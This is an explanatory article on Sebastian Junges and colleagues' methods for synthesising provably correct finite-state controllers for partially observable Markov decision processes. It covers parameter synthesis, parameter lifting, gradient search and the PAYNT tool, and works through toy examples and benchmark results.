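# Sebastian Junges on synthesizing finite-state controllers for POMDPs

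## What does it mean to compute a provably correct controller for an agent that cannot see everything?

Controller synthesis is the automatic construction of a decision rule for an agent from a mathematical model of its surroundings and a requirement the rule must meet. Sebastian Junges works on a hard version of the problem, in which the effects of actions are partly random and the agent cannot observe the full state it is in. For example, a robot may sense the colour of the floor but not its own position. Junges and his co-authors have developed methods that produce a small controller and a proof that it meets the requirement in the model.

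According to his CV, Junges received his doctorate from RWTH Aachen University in 2020, was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, until August 2021, and then moved to Radboud University in Nijmegen. The research is joint work. Junges was first author on one of the early papers, Roman Andriushchenko of Brno University of Technology on several later ones, and Linus Heck of Radboud on one in 2025.

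### The model and what the agent sees of it

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a world that moves in steps. It has a finite set S of states, one of them the initial state, and a set of actions. At each step, the agent sees the current state s and then picks an action a, and the world moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a).

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) extends an MDP with a set Z of observations and a function O that assigns one observation to each state. In state s, the agent sees only O(s), not s itself, so two states with the same observation look identical to it.

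A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the observations and actions so far; some of the papers call it a strategy. In an MDP the agent loses nothing by looking only at the current state, at least for goals such as reaching a target with the highest possible probability. In a POMDP the past matters, because it carries information about the hidden state. The belief condenses that information into a probability distribution over the states the agent could be in, given what it has observed and done. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2023), in *Search and Explore*, define the update by Bayes' rule. If the agent has belief b, takes action a and then observes z′, its new belief in a state s′ with that observation is

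b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · P(s′ | s, a) / P(z′ | b, a),

where the denominator is the overall probability of observing z′ after a. All other states get probability 0. An agent that tracked its belief exactly could act optimally on the belief alone.

### Memory in a two-step example

In a toy model, two states, s0 and s1, look the same to the agent, which starts in s0. In s0, action a leads to s1 and action b ends in failure. In s1, action b reaches the goal and action a ends in failure, so the right plan is a, then b.

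A deterministic controller without memory cannot carry it out, because it always makes the same choice on the same observation. If it always chooses a, the agent reaches s1 and fails there; if it always chooses b, the agent fails immediately. Either way, the probability of success is 0. A memoryless controller that randomises, choosing a with probability p at every step, succeeds if it chooses a first and b second. This has probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. A deterministic controller that can remember whether it has already made a move succeeds with probability 1.

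A finite-state controller (FSC) makes this kind of memory precise. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, write it as a tuple (N, n0, γ, δ). N is a finite set of memory nodes and n0 the node in which the controller starts. In node n, on observation z, the controller takes the action γ(n, z) and moves to the node δ(n, z). With z for the observation that s0 and s1 share, the successful controller has two nodes:

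- γ(n0, z) = a and δ(n0, z) = n1
- γ(n1, z) = b and δ(n1, z) = n1

A controller with k nodes is called a k-FSC, so this is a 2-FSC, and a 1-FSC has no memory. Node counts from different papers are not strictly comparable, because the papers define controllers differently. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) allows randomised controllers, in which γ and δ return probability distributions and the next node may also depend on the action just taken. *Search and Explore* uses deterministic controllers, but the next node may depend on the next observation as well as the current one.

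Once the controller is fixed, no choices remain, so the POMDP and the controller together form a purely random process called the induced Markov chain. Its states are pairs (s, n) of a world state and a memory node, so it has at most |S| × |N| states. The probabilities of reaching the goal from each state solve a system of linear equations. For the memoryless controller above, let x0 and x1 be the probabilities of success from s0 and s1. Then x0 = p · x1 and x1 = 1 − p, so x0 = p(1 − p), as before.

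The equations matter more when the chain has loops. Suppose every action in the toy model has a 0.1 chance of slipping, which leaves the agent where it was. The 2-FSC may now switch to b while the agent is still in s0. From s1 and node n1, the probability of success x satisfies x = 0.9 + 0.1x, so x = 1. From s0 and node n1, the agent can only slip or fail, so the probability of success is 0. From the start, the controller succeeds with probability 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9.

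### Goals without discounting

The specification is the requirement that the controller is proved to meet. The standard one in these papers is a reach-avoid specification, which requires the agent to reach a goal state with probability above some threshold λ, without entering a bad state on the way. Other specifications bound the expected reward or cost accumulated before the agent reaches its target. Andriushchenko and colleagues' 2022 method also accepts several such constraints at once and optimises one quantity among the controllers that satisfy them.

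As Junges and colleagues pointed out, most POMDP solvers instead maximise expected discounted reward, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by dᵗ for some discount factor d below 1. This can favour a policy that is less likely to reach the goal. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and d is 0.95, a policy that reaches it in one step half of the time, and otherwise never, scores 0.475. A policy that is certain to reach it, but takes 20 steps, scores about 0.36. Discounting therefore ranks the first policy higher, although it fails half of the time.

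Undiscounted goals are also more general. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, note that undiscounted rewards cover both finite-horizon and discounted ones. Discounting by d has the same effect as a world that ends with probability 1 − d after every step, which an ordinary transition can express. The drawback is that undiscounted goals have no horizon beyond which an algorithm can ignore the future with a known error. Discounting provides one because whatever happens far enough ahead hardly affects the total.

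### Why settle for finite memory

Storing exact beliefs can require unlimited memory even in tiny models. In the slippery version of the toy model, suppose the agent keeps playing a without failing. After n steps, the odds that it is in s1 rather than s0 are 9n to 1, so every step produces a new belief. Yet no policy beats the two-node controller's 0.9 chance of success, because after the first a, the belief favours s1 so strongly that any action but b would lose most of that chance.

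In other POMDPs, attaining the maximal reach-avoid probability can require infinite memory, and Andriushchenko and colleagues stress that an FSC attaining it generally does not exist. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem of this kind, whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. They proved the same for POMDPs with discounted rewards, with undiscounted rewards, and with the goal of avoiding certain states.

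Restricting a controller to finite memory loses less than these results might suggest. If some policy reaches a goal with probability strictly above λ, its probability of doing so already exceeds λ within some finite number of steps, and a finite controller can store every history of that length. Staying safe forever is harder because a run that has been safe so far can still fail later. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues proved in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) that finite memory suffices for safety too. A single finite-memory policy stays safe with certainty from every belief where some policy can, and a run that stays safe forever enters this set of beliefs with probability 1. The controller therefore only has to steer enough runs into the set within a bounded time and then switch to the safe policy.

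A computer could in principle list all controllers in order of size, check each one, and stop at the first that exceeds the threshold. If a suitable policy exists, the search ends. If none exists, it may go on forever, and undecidability means that no algorithm can always detect this case. Limiting the number of nodes makes the problem decidable but still hard. Finding the best deterministic controller of a fixed size is NP-complete, so all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

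None of this bounds how many nodes a problem needs, and too few can be expensive. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, proved a lower bound on the value that any controller with B bits of memory, that is 2^B nodes, must lose. In one of their examples an agent tracks a target that moves at random around a ring of K positions, and it earns 1 for each correct guess. The sensor reports the target's position with probability q and otherwise only its last displacement. When every reading is reliable and 2^B divides K, the best B-bit controller loses exactly

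d(1 − q)/(1 − d) · (1 − 2^B/K)

compared with unlimited memory. With 16 positions, d = 0.9 and q = 0.5, a controller with four nodes loses 3.375 out of a possible 10, and one with sixteen loses nothing. The result concerns discounted rewards, but the difficulty is general: the agent has to remember where the target was, and four nodes cannot hold sixteen answers.

### What "provably correct" covers

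A probabilistic model checker, a program that determines whether a probabilistic model meets a specification, can prove a controller correct by analysing the induced Markov chain. Most of this work uses Storm, which is a decade old and can handle POMDPs, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that Junges co-wrote. Checking a given controller takes time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller, as Chakraborty and colleagues note, but the search for one is undecidable. A method can therefore guess controllers in any way, since only the final check has to be trustworthy. Planners such as POMCP and DESPOT instead choose each action at run time by sampling possible futures. They scale well but give no guarantee before deployment.

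The check proves that this controller meets this specification in this model. In the toy model without slipping, the 2-FSC provably reaches the goal with probability above 0.95. With a slip probability of 0.1, the same controller reaches it with probability 0.9, so the claim is false. The computation does not test which of the two models fits the real floor. The guarantee does not cover hazards that the specification leaves out, and a threshold of 0.9 permits failure in almost one run in ten. Showing that no better controller exists takes a separate argument about all the other controllers.

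The model checker's arithmetic can also introduce errors. Many tools use value iteration, which starts with an underestimate for every state and repeatedly updates it by looking one step ahead. The estimates converge to the true values only in the limit, but for years tools stopped once the estimates had almost ceased to change. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* reports that on an MDP with 41 states and a correct answer of 0.5, the model checkers PRISM and MRMC returned about 0.1943 and 0, respectively.

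In *A Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2023), Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues compared the standard algorithms for speed and correctness. Their rewritten study, *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2026), includes a family of MDPs built to be numerically hard, in which the minimal and maximal probabilities of reaching the target are 1/3 and 2/3. They found that at size 20, the old form of value iteration gave 0.247 and 0.500 in both Storm and another tool, mcsta. Policy iteration and linear programming are exact in theory, but their floating-point implementations also failed once the model was large enough. Storm's exact arithmetic gave the right answers but took longer.

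Value iteration can converge extremely slowly even after a controller is fixed and no choices remain. The hard family extends an earlier example, a Markov chain, on which it is already this slow. Sound variants of value iteration guarantee an error of at most a chosen ε. If such a variant computes 0.93 with an error of at most 0.001, the true value is above a threshold of 0.9. The old stopping rule does not bound the error, so the same figure from it would not prove this. The code can still contain errors, which other researchers have begun to address. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) gives a correctness proof for the algorithm that covers the rounding of its numbers.

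### The case for small controllers

Andriushchenko and colleagues argued in 2022 for controllers with few nodes, citing earlier research that small controllers are easier to explain and need less memory and computing power. To run one, the agent only has to look up an action and a next node. Many belief-based solvers instead produce policies that require the agent to keep updating its belief and do floating-point calculations before each action, which *Search and Explore* notes also complicates later analysis. The number of nodes is only a rough measure of simplicity, because a controller with two nodes and 500 observations can still have a thousand entries in its table.

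Deterministic controllers are also easier to debug and test than randomised ones, because the same history always leads to the same action. But randomisation can stand in for memory. In the toy model it lifts a one-node controller from 0 to 1/4, and Junges and colleagues cite work in which a little memory combined with randomisation replaces a lot of memory. The group has worked on randomised controllers using parametric Markov chains, whose transition probabilities contain unknowns, and on deterministic ones using the search tool PAYNT.

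## How does finding a controller become a problem of choosing parameters?

A randomised controller is a list of probabilities, one for each action it may take and one for each memory node it may move to next. In the 2018 UAI conference paper *Finite-state Controllers of POMDPs via Parameter Synthesis*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues wrote all these probabilities into the model as unknown parameters. This turns the POMDP into a parametric Markov chain (pMC). Finding a controller then means finding values for the parameters, and tools for that already existed.

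### Turning choices into parameters

The construction fixes the number of controller nodes, k, and pairs every POMDP state s with every node n. From a pair (s, n), the controller draws an action, the POMDP moves to a new state, and the controller draws its next node. The probability of this step is the product of the probabilities of those three events. The POMDP fixes the probability of moving to the new state, and the other two probabilities are parameters.

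In the paper's own example, which differs from the previous section's toy model, action a1 leads from state s1 to state s2 with probability 0.6. Let p be the probability that the controller chooses a1 in node n1, and q1 the probability that it then stays in n1. The transition from (s1, n1) to (s2, n1) has probability 0.6·p·q1. If p = q1 = 0.5, this probability is 0.15. The last option at each choice needs no parameter because its probability is whatever remains. Here, the only other action has probability 1 − p.

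States with the same observation must also share their parameters. In the toy model, s0 and s1 look alike, so one parameter p governs both, and the probability of success is p(1 − p). If s1 had its own parameter r, the probability would be p(1 − r), and setting p = 1 and r = 0 would make success certain. But no memoryless controller could do this, because its choice depends only on the current observation, which is the same in both states.

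The correspondence theorem states that every assignment of valid probabilities to the parameters describes a k-FSC, that every k-FSC comes from such an assignment, and that the induced Markov chains are the same. A controller with k nodes that meets the specification therefore exists exactly when some valid assignment meets it, and that assignment describes the controller.

With two nodes, the toy model has six parameters, of which only three affect the result. They are the probabilities p0 and p1 of choosing a in nodes n0 and n1, and the probability q of staying in n0 after choosing a there. The agent succeeds with probability

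p0 · (q(1 − p0) + (1 − q)(1 − p1)).

Setting p0 = 1, q = 0 and p1 = 0 gives the deterministic two-node controller, which has a value of 1. Deterministic controllers are the special case in which every parameter is 0 or 1.

Adding memory makes the number of parameters grow rapidly. With k nodes, an observation with m available actions needs k(m − 1) parameters for the actions and k·m·(k − 1) for the next nodes. For two actions, that makes 1 parameter with one node, 6 with two nodes and 120 with eight. Over all observations, the total is O(|Z|·k²·max|A|), where max|A| is the largest number of actions available under any observation.

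The form of the pMC depends on what information the controller may use to update its memory. Junges and colleagues worked through several alternatives in their 2017 version. For example, if the next memory node cannot depend on the action just taken, the controller has fewer parameters, but each one appears in more transitions.

### Why the two problems are equally hard

The translation shows that choosing parameters is at least as hard as finding a controller. To show the converse, Junges and colleagues had to translate pMCs back into POMDPs. A direct translation can fail when the same parameter appears in different kinds of choice. Suppose p belongs to a three-way choice in one state and a two-way choice in another. The two states cannot share an observation, because they offer different numbers of actions. But if their observations differ, a controller can use a different value of p in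 each.

The proof therefore uses simple pMCs, in which every transition probability is a constant, a single parameter p, or 1 − p. Each parameter becomes an observation, and each state that branches with probabilities p and 1 − p becomes a state with two actions. A simple pMC with n states and m parameters thus yields a POMDP with n states and m observations, and the POMDP's memoryless controllers correspond to assignments of values to the parameters.

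The same scheme handles controllers with memory by unfolding the memory into the state space. The unfolded POMDP contains k copies of every state. The agent observes which copy it is in, and each of its actions also selects the next copy. A memoryless controller for this larger model corresponds to a k-node controller for the original. Further steps turn the model into a simple pMC by splitting choices among many actions into a series of two-way choices and moving the random outcome of each action into an extra state.

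All these translations take polynomial time, at least if input size is measured by the number of nodes k rather than the number of digits in k. "Equally hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm for either problem would give one for the other, though the two problems may take different amounts of time to solve in practice.

Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the search for randomised controllers as ETR-complete and the search for deterministic ones as NP-complete. ETR stands for the existential theory of the reals, the set of true statements that some real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. One such statement is that there are numbers p, x0 and x1 with 0 ≤ p ≤ 1, x0 = p·x1, x1 = 1 − p and x0 ≥ 0.2. This statement is true exactly when the toy model has a memoryless controller that succeeds with probability at least 0.2. The complexity class ETR contains every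 problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate into this form. It lies between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows whether it is larger than NP.

Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, proved ETR-completeness for thresholds of the form "at least λ" or "at most λ". For strict thresholds such as "above λ", which matter most here, they showed only that the problem is NP-hard and lies in ETR, which leaves a gap between the lower and upper bounds. Winkler, Junges and colleagues (2019) had already reported the same pattern in *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*. According to both papers, the problem for pMCs takes only polynomial time once the number of parameters is fixed, however many states there are. The difficulty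 therefore comes from the number of parameters, which grows as the controller is given more memory.

### Proving a whole range of controllers at once

With a threshold of 0.2, the memoryless toy controller works for every p between about 0.276 and 0.724. A set of controllers that all meet the specification is called a permissive controller, which Junges and colleagues defined for k-FSCs in 2017. One use is robustness, since the guarantee still holds if an agent is supposed to choose a with probability 0.5 but a flaw in its random-number generator makes it 0.53. To find such a set, Junges and colleagues proposed sampling several good controllers, drawing a region of parameter values around them that excludes any known bad ones, and then proving that every controller in the region meets the specification.

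Infinitely many values can't be checked one by one, so the proof uses parameter lifting, which Tim Quatmann, Junges and others introduced in 2016. This method lets a parameter take a different value from the range in each state, which turns the pMC into an ordinary MDP. A model checker then computes the worst result that any combination of these values can produce. If that result meets the threshold, so does every controller in the range.

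For p between 0.45 and 0.55, the worst case takes p = 0.45 in s0 and p = 0.55 in s1. The bound is 0.45 · 0.45 = 0.2025, which proves the range correct. For p between 0.3 and 0.7, the bound is 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09, which is too low to prove the range correct, although the true minimum on that range is 0.21. The method then halves the range and tries again on each part, halving further where needed. It proves the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7 correct in ten pieces.

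The same method can show that no good controller exists, by computing an upper bound for each piece and getting every bound below the threshold. Eight pieces are enough to prove that no memoryless controller for the toy problem succeeds with probability above 0.3. The proof gets longer as the threshold approaches the true maximum of 0.25. At 0.25 it never finishes, because any interval of positive width that contains p = 0.5 has an upper bound above 0.25. This is why such proofs usually show that a controller is within some small ε of the optimum rather than exactly optimal.

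Splitting becomes slow with many parameters, since halving the range of each of 20 parameters already gives about a million pieces. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) addresses the cause, which is that the abstraction treats separate uses of the same parameter as unrelated. Its "big-step" transformation merges steps that use the same parameter before the abstraction starts. In the toy model it would produce one transition with probability p(1 − p), which lies between 0.21 and 0.25 for p from 0.3 to 0.7, so a single check is enough. The older method could not handle such a transition because it required probabilities that only rise or only fall as a parameter grows. The new method took seconds to solve some benchmarks with up to 100 parameters that could not be solved before.

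Standard parameter lifting also excludes values that make a transition disappear, such as p = 0 in the toy model. This doesn't affect whether some k-FSC can exceed a strict reach-avoid threshold, because Junges and colleagues proved that if any k-FSC does, so does one that gives every available action a positive probability. The perfect two-node toy controller uses only zeros and ones, but shifting each of its three relevant values by 0.01 still gives a success probability of about 0.970.

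### What the first experiments found

Junges and colleagues tested the approach on seven POMDPs with 16 to 4,885 states, allowing 1,800 seconds and 16 GB of memory per run. They compared two ways of searching for parameter values. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidate points through the parameter space, steers them towards the best points found so far, and model-checks each point it visits. Quadratically constrained quadratic programming (QCQP) works on the equations for the success probabilities. These equations are hard to solve directly because they multiply unknowns together, so the method repeatedly solves an easier convex problem that replaces them around its current guess.

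The baselines were PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP, two prototype tools that place no limit on memory. On a slippery grid with traps and 17 states, PRISM-POMDP ran out of time, while SolvePOMDP found a best success probability of 0.93 in 95 seconds. The parameter methods had to reach 0.929:

| Nodes | Parameters | Particle swarm | QCQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | timed out | timed out |
| 2 | 15 | 4 s | timed out |
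| 4 | 63 | 76 s | 767 s |
| 8 | 255 | timed out | timed out |

Adding two unused nodes turns any two-node controller into a four-node one, so the searches with more nodes had at least as many solutions to find. Particle swarm, at least, still took longer with more nodes. Memory was hardly needed on this grid, since particle swarm found a memoryless controller in under a second with a threshold of 0.928.

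In a load/unload problem, by contrast, a second node greatly reduced the expected cost. Parameter lifting proved in under a second that no memoryless controller has an expected cost below 82. Particle swarm found a two-node controller with a cost of at most 10.6 in 9 seconds, and lifting then showed that even eight nodes cannot bring the cost below 10.5. Search alone could not have shown that one node was too few or that more than two would help little.

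On a protocol model called NRP, increasing the controller from one node to eight raised the number of parameters from 8 to 911. Particle swarm's time rose from under a second to 43 seconds, and QCQP's time rose to 15 seconds. Restricting how the controller could move between nodes helped in some cases. On a small maze, a four-node controller that could only stay in its node or advance to the next one had 81 parameters instead of 219, and particle swarm reached a near-optimal cost in 7 seconds instead of 93. Neither search method was better on every model. QCQP timed out on nearly every maze run but was much faster than particle swarm on a network model.

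Neither baseline could solve that network model, which has 2,729 states. QCQP found a memoryless controller with a cost of at most 10 in 43 seconds. Lifting could show only that every controller with up to four nodes has a cost of at least 5, so the optimum for that size may be little more than half the cost achieved. The new methods also did well on a cryptographic protocol where the baselines failed, but this means little because every memoryless controller turned out to have the same success probability. On a small grid with 17 states, SolvePOMDP found the optimum in 0.4 seconds, while particle swarm took 7.4 seconds to get close to it.

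A third use of pMCs is to compute a formula for the result, which is how the constant probability was discovered. A procedure called state elimination removes states one at a time and adjusts the remaining transitions until it produces an expression such as p(1 − p). A short formula makes it easy to see how each choice affects the outcome. But the formula for the network model with one node took 464 seconds to compute and had roughly a million terms.

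### Following the gradient

Particle swarm needs many model-checking runs because each run evaluates only one point. *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability* (Heck, Spel and colleagues, 2021) also computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move in by measuring how fast the result changes with each parameter. The paper differentiates the equations of the Markov chain rather than the complete formula for the result, because that formula can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. At fixed parameter values the differentiated equations are linear, so solving one linear system gives the result, and solving one more per parameter gives the derivative with respect to that parameter.

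Differentiating the toy model's equations, x0 = p·x1 and x1 = 1 − p, gives x0′ = x1 + p·x1′ and x1′ = −1, so x0′ = 1 − 2p. At p = 0.1 the derivative is 0.8, so p should increase. Two steps of 0.1 bring p to 0.3, where the success probability is 0.21, above the threshold of 0.2.

The variant that worked best, Momentum-Sign, uses only the sign of each derivative and keeps some of the speed of earlier steps. If a parameter leaves its permitted range, the method moves it back to the boundary. With two hours per run, Momentum-Sign beat particle swarm on every benchmark and was often at least ten times faster than QCQP, which won only on a family of rock-sampling problems. On a maze with 61,000 states and 29,749 parameters, all gradient runs timed out.

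Part of the speed came from the benchmarks. In many of them, the best value of a parameter was often at the edge of its range, so a method that kept moving in one direction got there quickly. In a refuelling problem, 570 of the 794 parameters had their best value at the edge, so the best controllers found there hardly randomise at many of their choices.

A gradient search can also stop at a local optimum, a point that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. The two-node toy controller has one at p0 = 0.5, q = 1 and p1 = 0.8, where it always stays in n0 and succeeds with probability 1/4. Using n1 occasionally would lower that probability, because in n1 the controller usually chooses a, the wrong action in s1. Changing all three parameters together can produce a controller that always succeeds.

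When Heck and colleagues' method gets stuck below the threshold, it restarts from a random point. A model checker can prove that a controller it finds meets the threshold, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, and the best value found may be far from the best possible. Andriushchenko and colleagues cited this lack of practical guarantees as a reason to give up randomisation. There are only finitely many deterministic controllers with k nodes, so a search can in principle rule out all but the best, and *Model Repair Revamped* (2021) had already adapted the correspondence theorem to deterministic controllers.

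## How does PAYNT search billions of controllers without testing each one?

There are usually far too many deterministic controllers of a fixed size to check one by one. PAYNT, built on Storm and released in 2021, rules out many candidates with a single calculation.

### Sketches and families

PAYNT takes a specification and a sketch, which is a model with holes. Each hole has a finite list of options. Filling every hole gives an ordinary Markov chain that Storm can check, and the chains from all possible fillings form a family.

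*An Oracle-Guided Approach to Constrained Policy Synthesis Under Uncertainty* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a power manager for a device that processes queued requests. The sketch leaves open the capacity of the queue (ten options), two thresholds that help divide the queue's fill level into four bands (five and four options), and the power mode for each band (three options each). The family therefore has 10 · 5 · 4 · 3⁴ = 16,200 members.

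A controller for a POMDP fits the same format. For every node and observation there is one hole, and each option combines an action with a next node. With k nodes, that makes k·|Z| holes with |Act|·k options each, so the number of deterministic k-FSCs is

(|Act| · k)^(k·|Z|).

The toy model has 16 two-node controllers, counting only the choices at the observation that s0 and s1 share. A model with four actions and six observations has 8¹², or about 69 billion, two-node controllers. Checking them all at a thousand per second would take more than two years. Adding a third node raises the number to about 2.7 · 10¹⁹.

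### One MDP for the whole family

*Shepherding Hordes of Markov Chains* (Češka, Jansen et al., 2019) introduced the main technique, abstraction refinement. It replaces the family with a single MDP in which the agent sees the full state and may fill a hole differently each time it comes up. Every controller in the family is a policy in this MDP, so the best policy is at least as good as the best controller, and the worst policy is at least as bad as the worst controller. Parameter lifting relaxes a parametric chain in much the same way.

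The MDP is easy to solve because nothing is hidden in it, and it can be small even when the family is large. In a 2019 maze benchmark, the family had 1,048,576 chains with an average of 134 states each, and the MDP had 203 states.

Suppose the specification requires a success probability of at least λ. Storm computes the best policy in the MDP, and there are three possible outcomes:

- The policy's value is below λ. Every controller in the family fails, and PAYNT discards them all.
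- The value is at least λ, and the policy is consistent, which means that it always fills the same hole in the same way. It is then a controller from the family, and the search ends.
- The value is at least λ, but the policy is inconsistent. PAYNT picks a hole that the policy fills in different ways, splits the family according to the options for that hole, and repeats the procedure on each part.

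In the toy model without slipping, the memoryless family has two members, "always a" and "always b". The best policy in the MDP takes a in s0 and b in s1, so the bound is 1. But the two states look alike, so this policy is inconsistent. Splitting the family gives one part where only a is available and another where only b is. Both have a bound of 0, so no memoryless deterministic controller ever succeeds.

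With two nodes the bound is still 1, since an agent that sees the state gains nothing from memory. Storm may return a policy that plays a, moves to n1 and plays b there. This policy is consistent, so the search ends after one step. But Storm could also return a policy that stays in n0, playing a in s0 and b in s1. In 2022, Andriushchenko and colleagues split a hole with two conflicting options into three parts, one for each of those options and one for all the rest. Here the first two parts have a bound of 0. The third contains the controllers that leave n0 after the first move, including the perfect one.

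To find the best controller rather than one that is good enough, PAYNT raises λ to the value of each better controller it finds. When no part of the family can beat the current best, that controller is optimal. The parts only get smaller, so the search must end, although in the worst case it solves about twice as many MDPs as there are controllers.

The search time depends heavily on the threshold. Češka and colleagues sorted all the controllers for their maze by whether the expected time to the goal was below a given threshold. The best possible expected time was about 9.8. With a threshold of 10, which only four controllers met, the sorting took 189 rounds and 5 seconds. With a threshold of 30, it took 55,875 rounds and 608 seconds. Checking the controllers one by one took nearly eight hours. A demanding threshold is easier because the search can reject large groups of controllers at once.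 With a middling threshold, many groups contain both controllers that meet it and controllers that miss it, so the search has to split them many times. The opposite holds for parameter lifting.

### Learning from one failed candidate

While abstraction refinement starts with the whole family, PAYNT's other technique starts with a single failing candidate and works out which others must fail for the same reason. It relies on a counterexample, a part of the candidate's Markov chain that violates the specification on its own. If only some of the holes affect that part, every candidate that fills those holes the same way also fails.

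In the power manager, for example, a queue with room for one request may lose too many requests whatever the other settings are. One failed candidate then rules out all 1,620 designs with that capacity. A logic solver tracks the remaining candidates and picks the next one to test.

Ordinary counterexamples often rule out very little. *Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a family of four chains. The first hole determines whether the chain moves from its start to state s1 or s2. From s1, it reaches a state t with probability 0.6 and a state f with probability 0.2. From s2, these probabilities are swapped. In both cases, the second hole determines whether the remaining 0.2 goes to t or f. The specification requires the probability of reaching t to be at most 0.3.

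| First hole | Second hole | Probability of reaching t |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | t | 0.8 |
| s1 | f | 0.6 |
| s2 | t | 0.4 |
| s2 | f | 0.2 |

Suppose the search tests the first chain. The ordinary counterexample is the path from the start through s1 to t, which has probability 0.8. Both holes affect this path, so the counterexample rules out only the first chain. The same happens with the other two bad chains, and the search continues until it happens to test the good one.

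But the MDP for this family also gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching t from each state. From s1, that probability is at least 0.6, no matter how the second hole is filled. Moving to s1 is therefore enough to exceed the limit of 0.3. The counterexample depends only on the first hole, so it rules out both chains that go through s1.

Finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete, so PAYNT builds a counterexample greedily. It first treats every hole as irrelevant and replaces each state that depends on a hole with that state's bound. If this is not enough to prove a violation, it adds the holes of one reachable state and tries again. This needs at most one model-checking run per hole. The result may not be the smallest counterexample, but in the 2021 tests the greedy method took milliseconds, while an exact method often took tenths of a second or more.

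The bounds helped more on some problems than on others. On a pole-balancing problem, they reduced the average share of relevant holes from 87% to 16%. On one version of a network protocol, the share fell only from 88% to 87%, because bounds for the whole family were too loose to help.

### Switching between the two techniques

Splitting a family tightens its bounds, and tighter bounds give better counterexamples. The 2021 hybrid method therefore alternates between the two techniques. It solves the MDP for one part of the family, and if the result is inconclusive, it uses the bounds from the MDP to search that part with counterexamples for a limited time. If time runs out, it splits the part and moves on. It also measures how many candidates each technique eliminates per second and gives more time to the faster one.

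The hybrid method's clearest success was on a version of Herman's protocol, in which identical stations in a ring pass tokens around until only one token is left. Each station has one bit of memory and a choice of biased coins, which gives 3.1 million possible protocols. Andriushchenko and colleagues set a limit on the expected number of rounds just below the best achievable value, so each method had to prove that no protocol meets it. Checking every protocol took more than 27 hours, and abstraction refinement alone took 47 hours. The hybrid method finished in 13.4 minutes. It solved only two MDPs and used their bounds for more than 14,000 counterexample steps.

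The hybrid method also does well when the MDP is much larger than the chains it represents. On a slippery grid where the MDP was 15 times larger, the standard settings of 2022 found no acceptable controller in 30 minutes, while the hybrid method found a good one in 3 seconds.

Later tests were less favourable to counterexamples. Heck and colleagues ran PAYNT on 106 synthesis problems with a limit of 30 minutes each. Abstraction refinement solved 86, counterexample search 24 and the hybrid method 23. The comparison is lopsided because the last two methods could not handle 57 of the problems at all, but each solved fewer than half of the other 49.

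Heck and colleagues' own method, SMPMC, solved 88. It fills the holes step by step with a logic solver and uses the MDP to check whether any way of filling the rest could still succeed. If none could, it records the failed combination, leaving out any hole that no reachable state depends on. This takes little computation, whereas generalising from a fully specified candidate is NP-hard.

### A maze with 9.4 million controllers

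The first release of PAYNT came with a maze problem. A robot starts in a random cell of a known maze, can sense only the walls around it, and sometimes moves wrongly. The sketch gives the robot one bit of memory and leaves open where it steers and how it updates the bit, which allows 9.4 million possible controllers. PAYNT searched them all in an hour, while checking them individually took more than a day.

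The best controller reaches the exit in about 9.8 steps on average, and more memory would not improve it. Three corridors run south from the top of the maze, and only the middle one leads to the exit. The robot cannot tell the corridors' six inner cells apart. If it starts in one of them, it first goes north, because four of the six are in the outer corridors, where north is the right direction. The walls at the top of each corridor are unique, so the robot then knows where it is.

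By 2025, the same search took less than a second. The older version needed 3,028 seconds on the same machine. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to a better rule for choosing which hole to split. For each hole h that the MDP's policy fills inconsistently, the new rule computes

score(h) = Σₛ visits(s) · (high(s, h) − low(s, h)).

Here visits(s) is the expected number of times the policy visits state s, and high and low are the largest and smallest estimated values of the conflicting options at s. PAYNT splits the hole with the highest score, where the inconsistency is likely to matter most. On the maze, this reduced the number of rounds by a factor of about 1,000.

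### Adding memory only where it helps

These searches start from a family of controllers, which grows very fast if every observation gets the same number of memory nodes. In 2022, Andriushchenko and colleagues added an outer loop that starts without memory and adds it to one observation at a time. If the inner search has found a controller, the loop looks for observations where that controller acts differently from the MDP's best policy. If not, it looks for observations where the MDP's best policy is inconsistent. It then estimates how much each of these observations affects the result and adds a node to the one with the largest effect.

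The running example is a smaller slippery maze with four actions and six observations, so it has the 69 billion two-node controllers counted above. The aim is to minimise the expected number of steps to the target. In the first round the controllers have no memory, and none is certain to reach the target. The robot needs to go right in one place with observation z1 and left in another, and it needs to go both up and down in cells with observation z4. The inconsistency at z1 matters more, so PAYNT gives z1 a second node.

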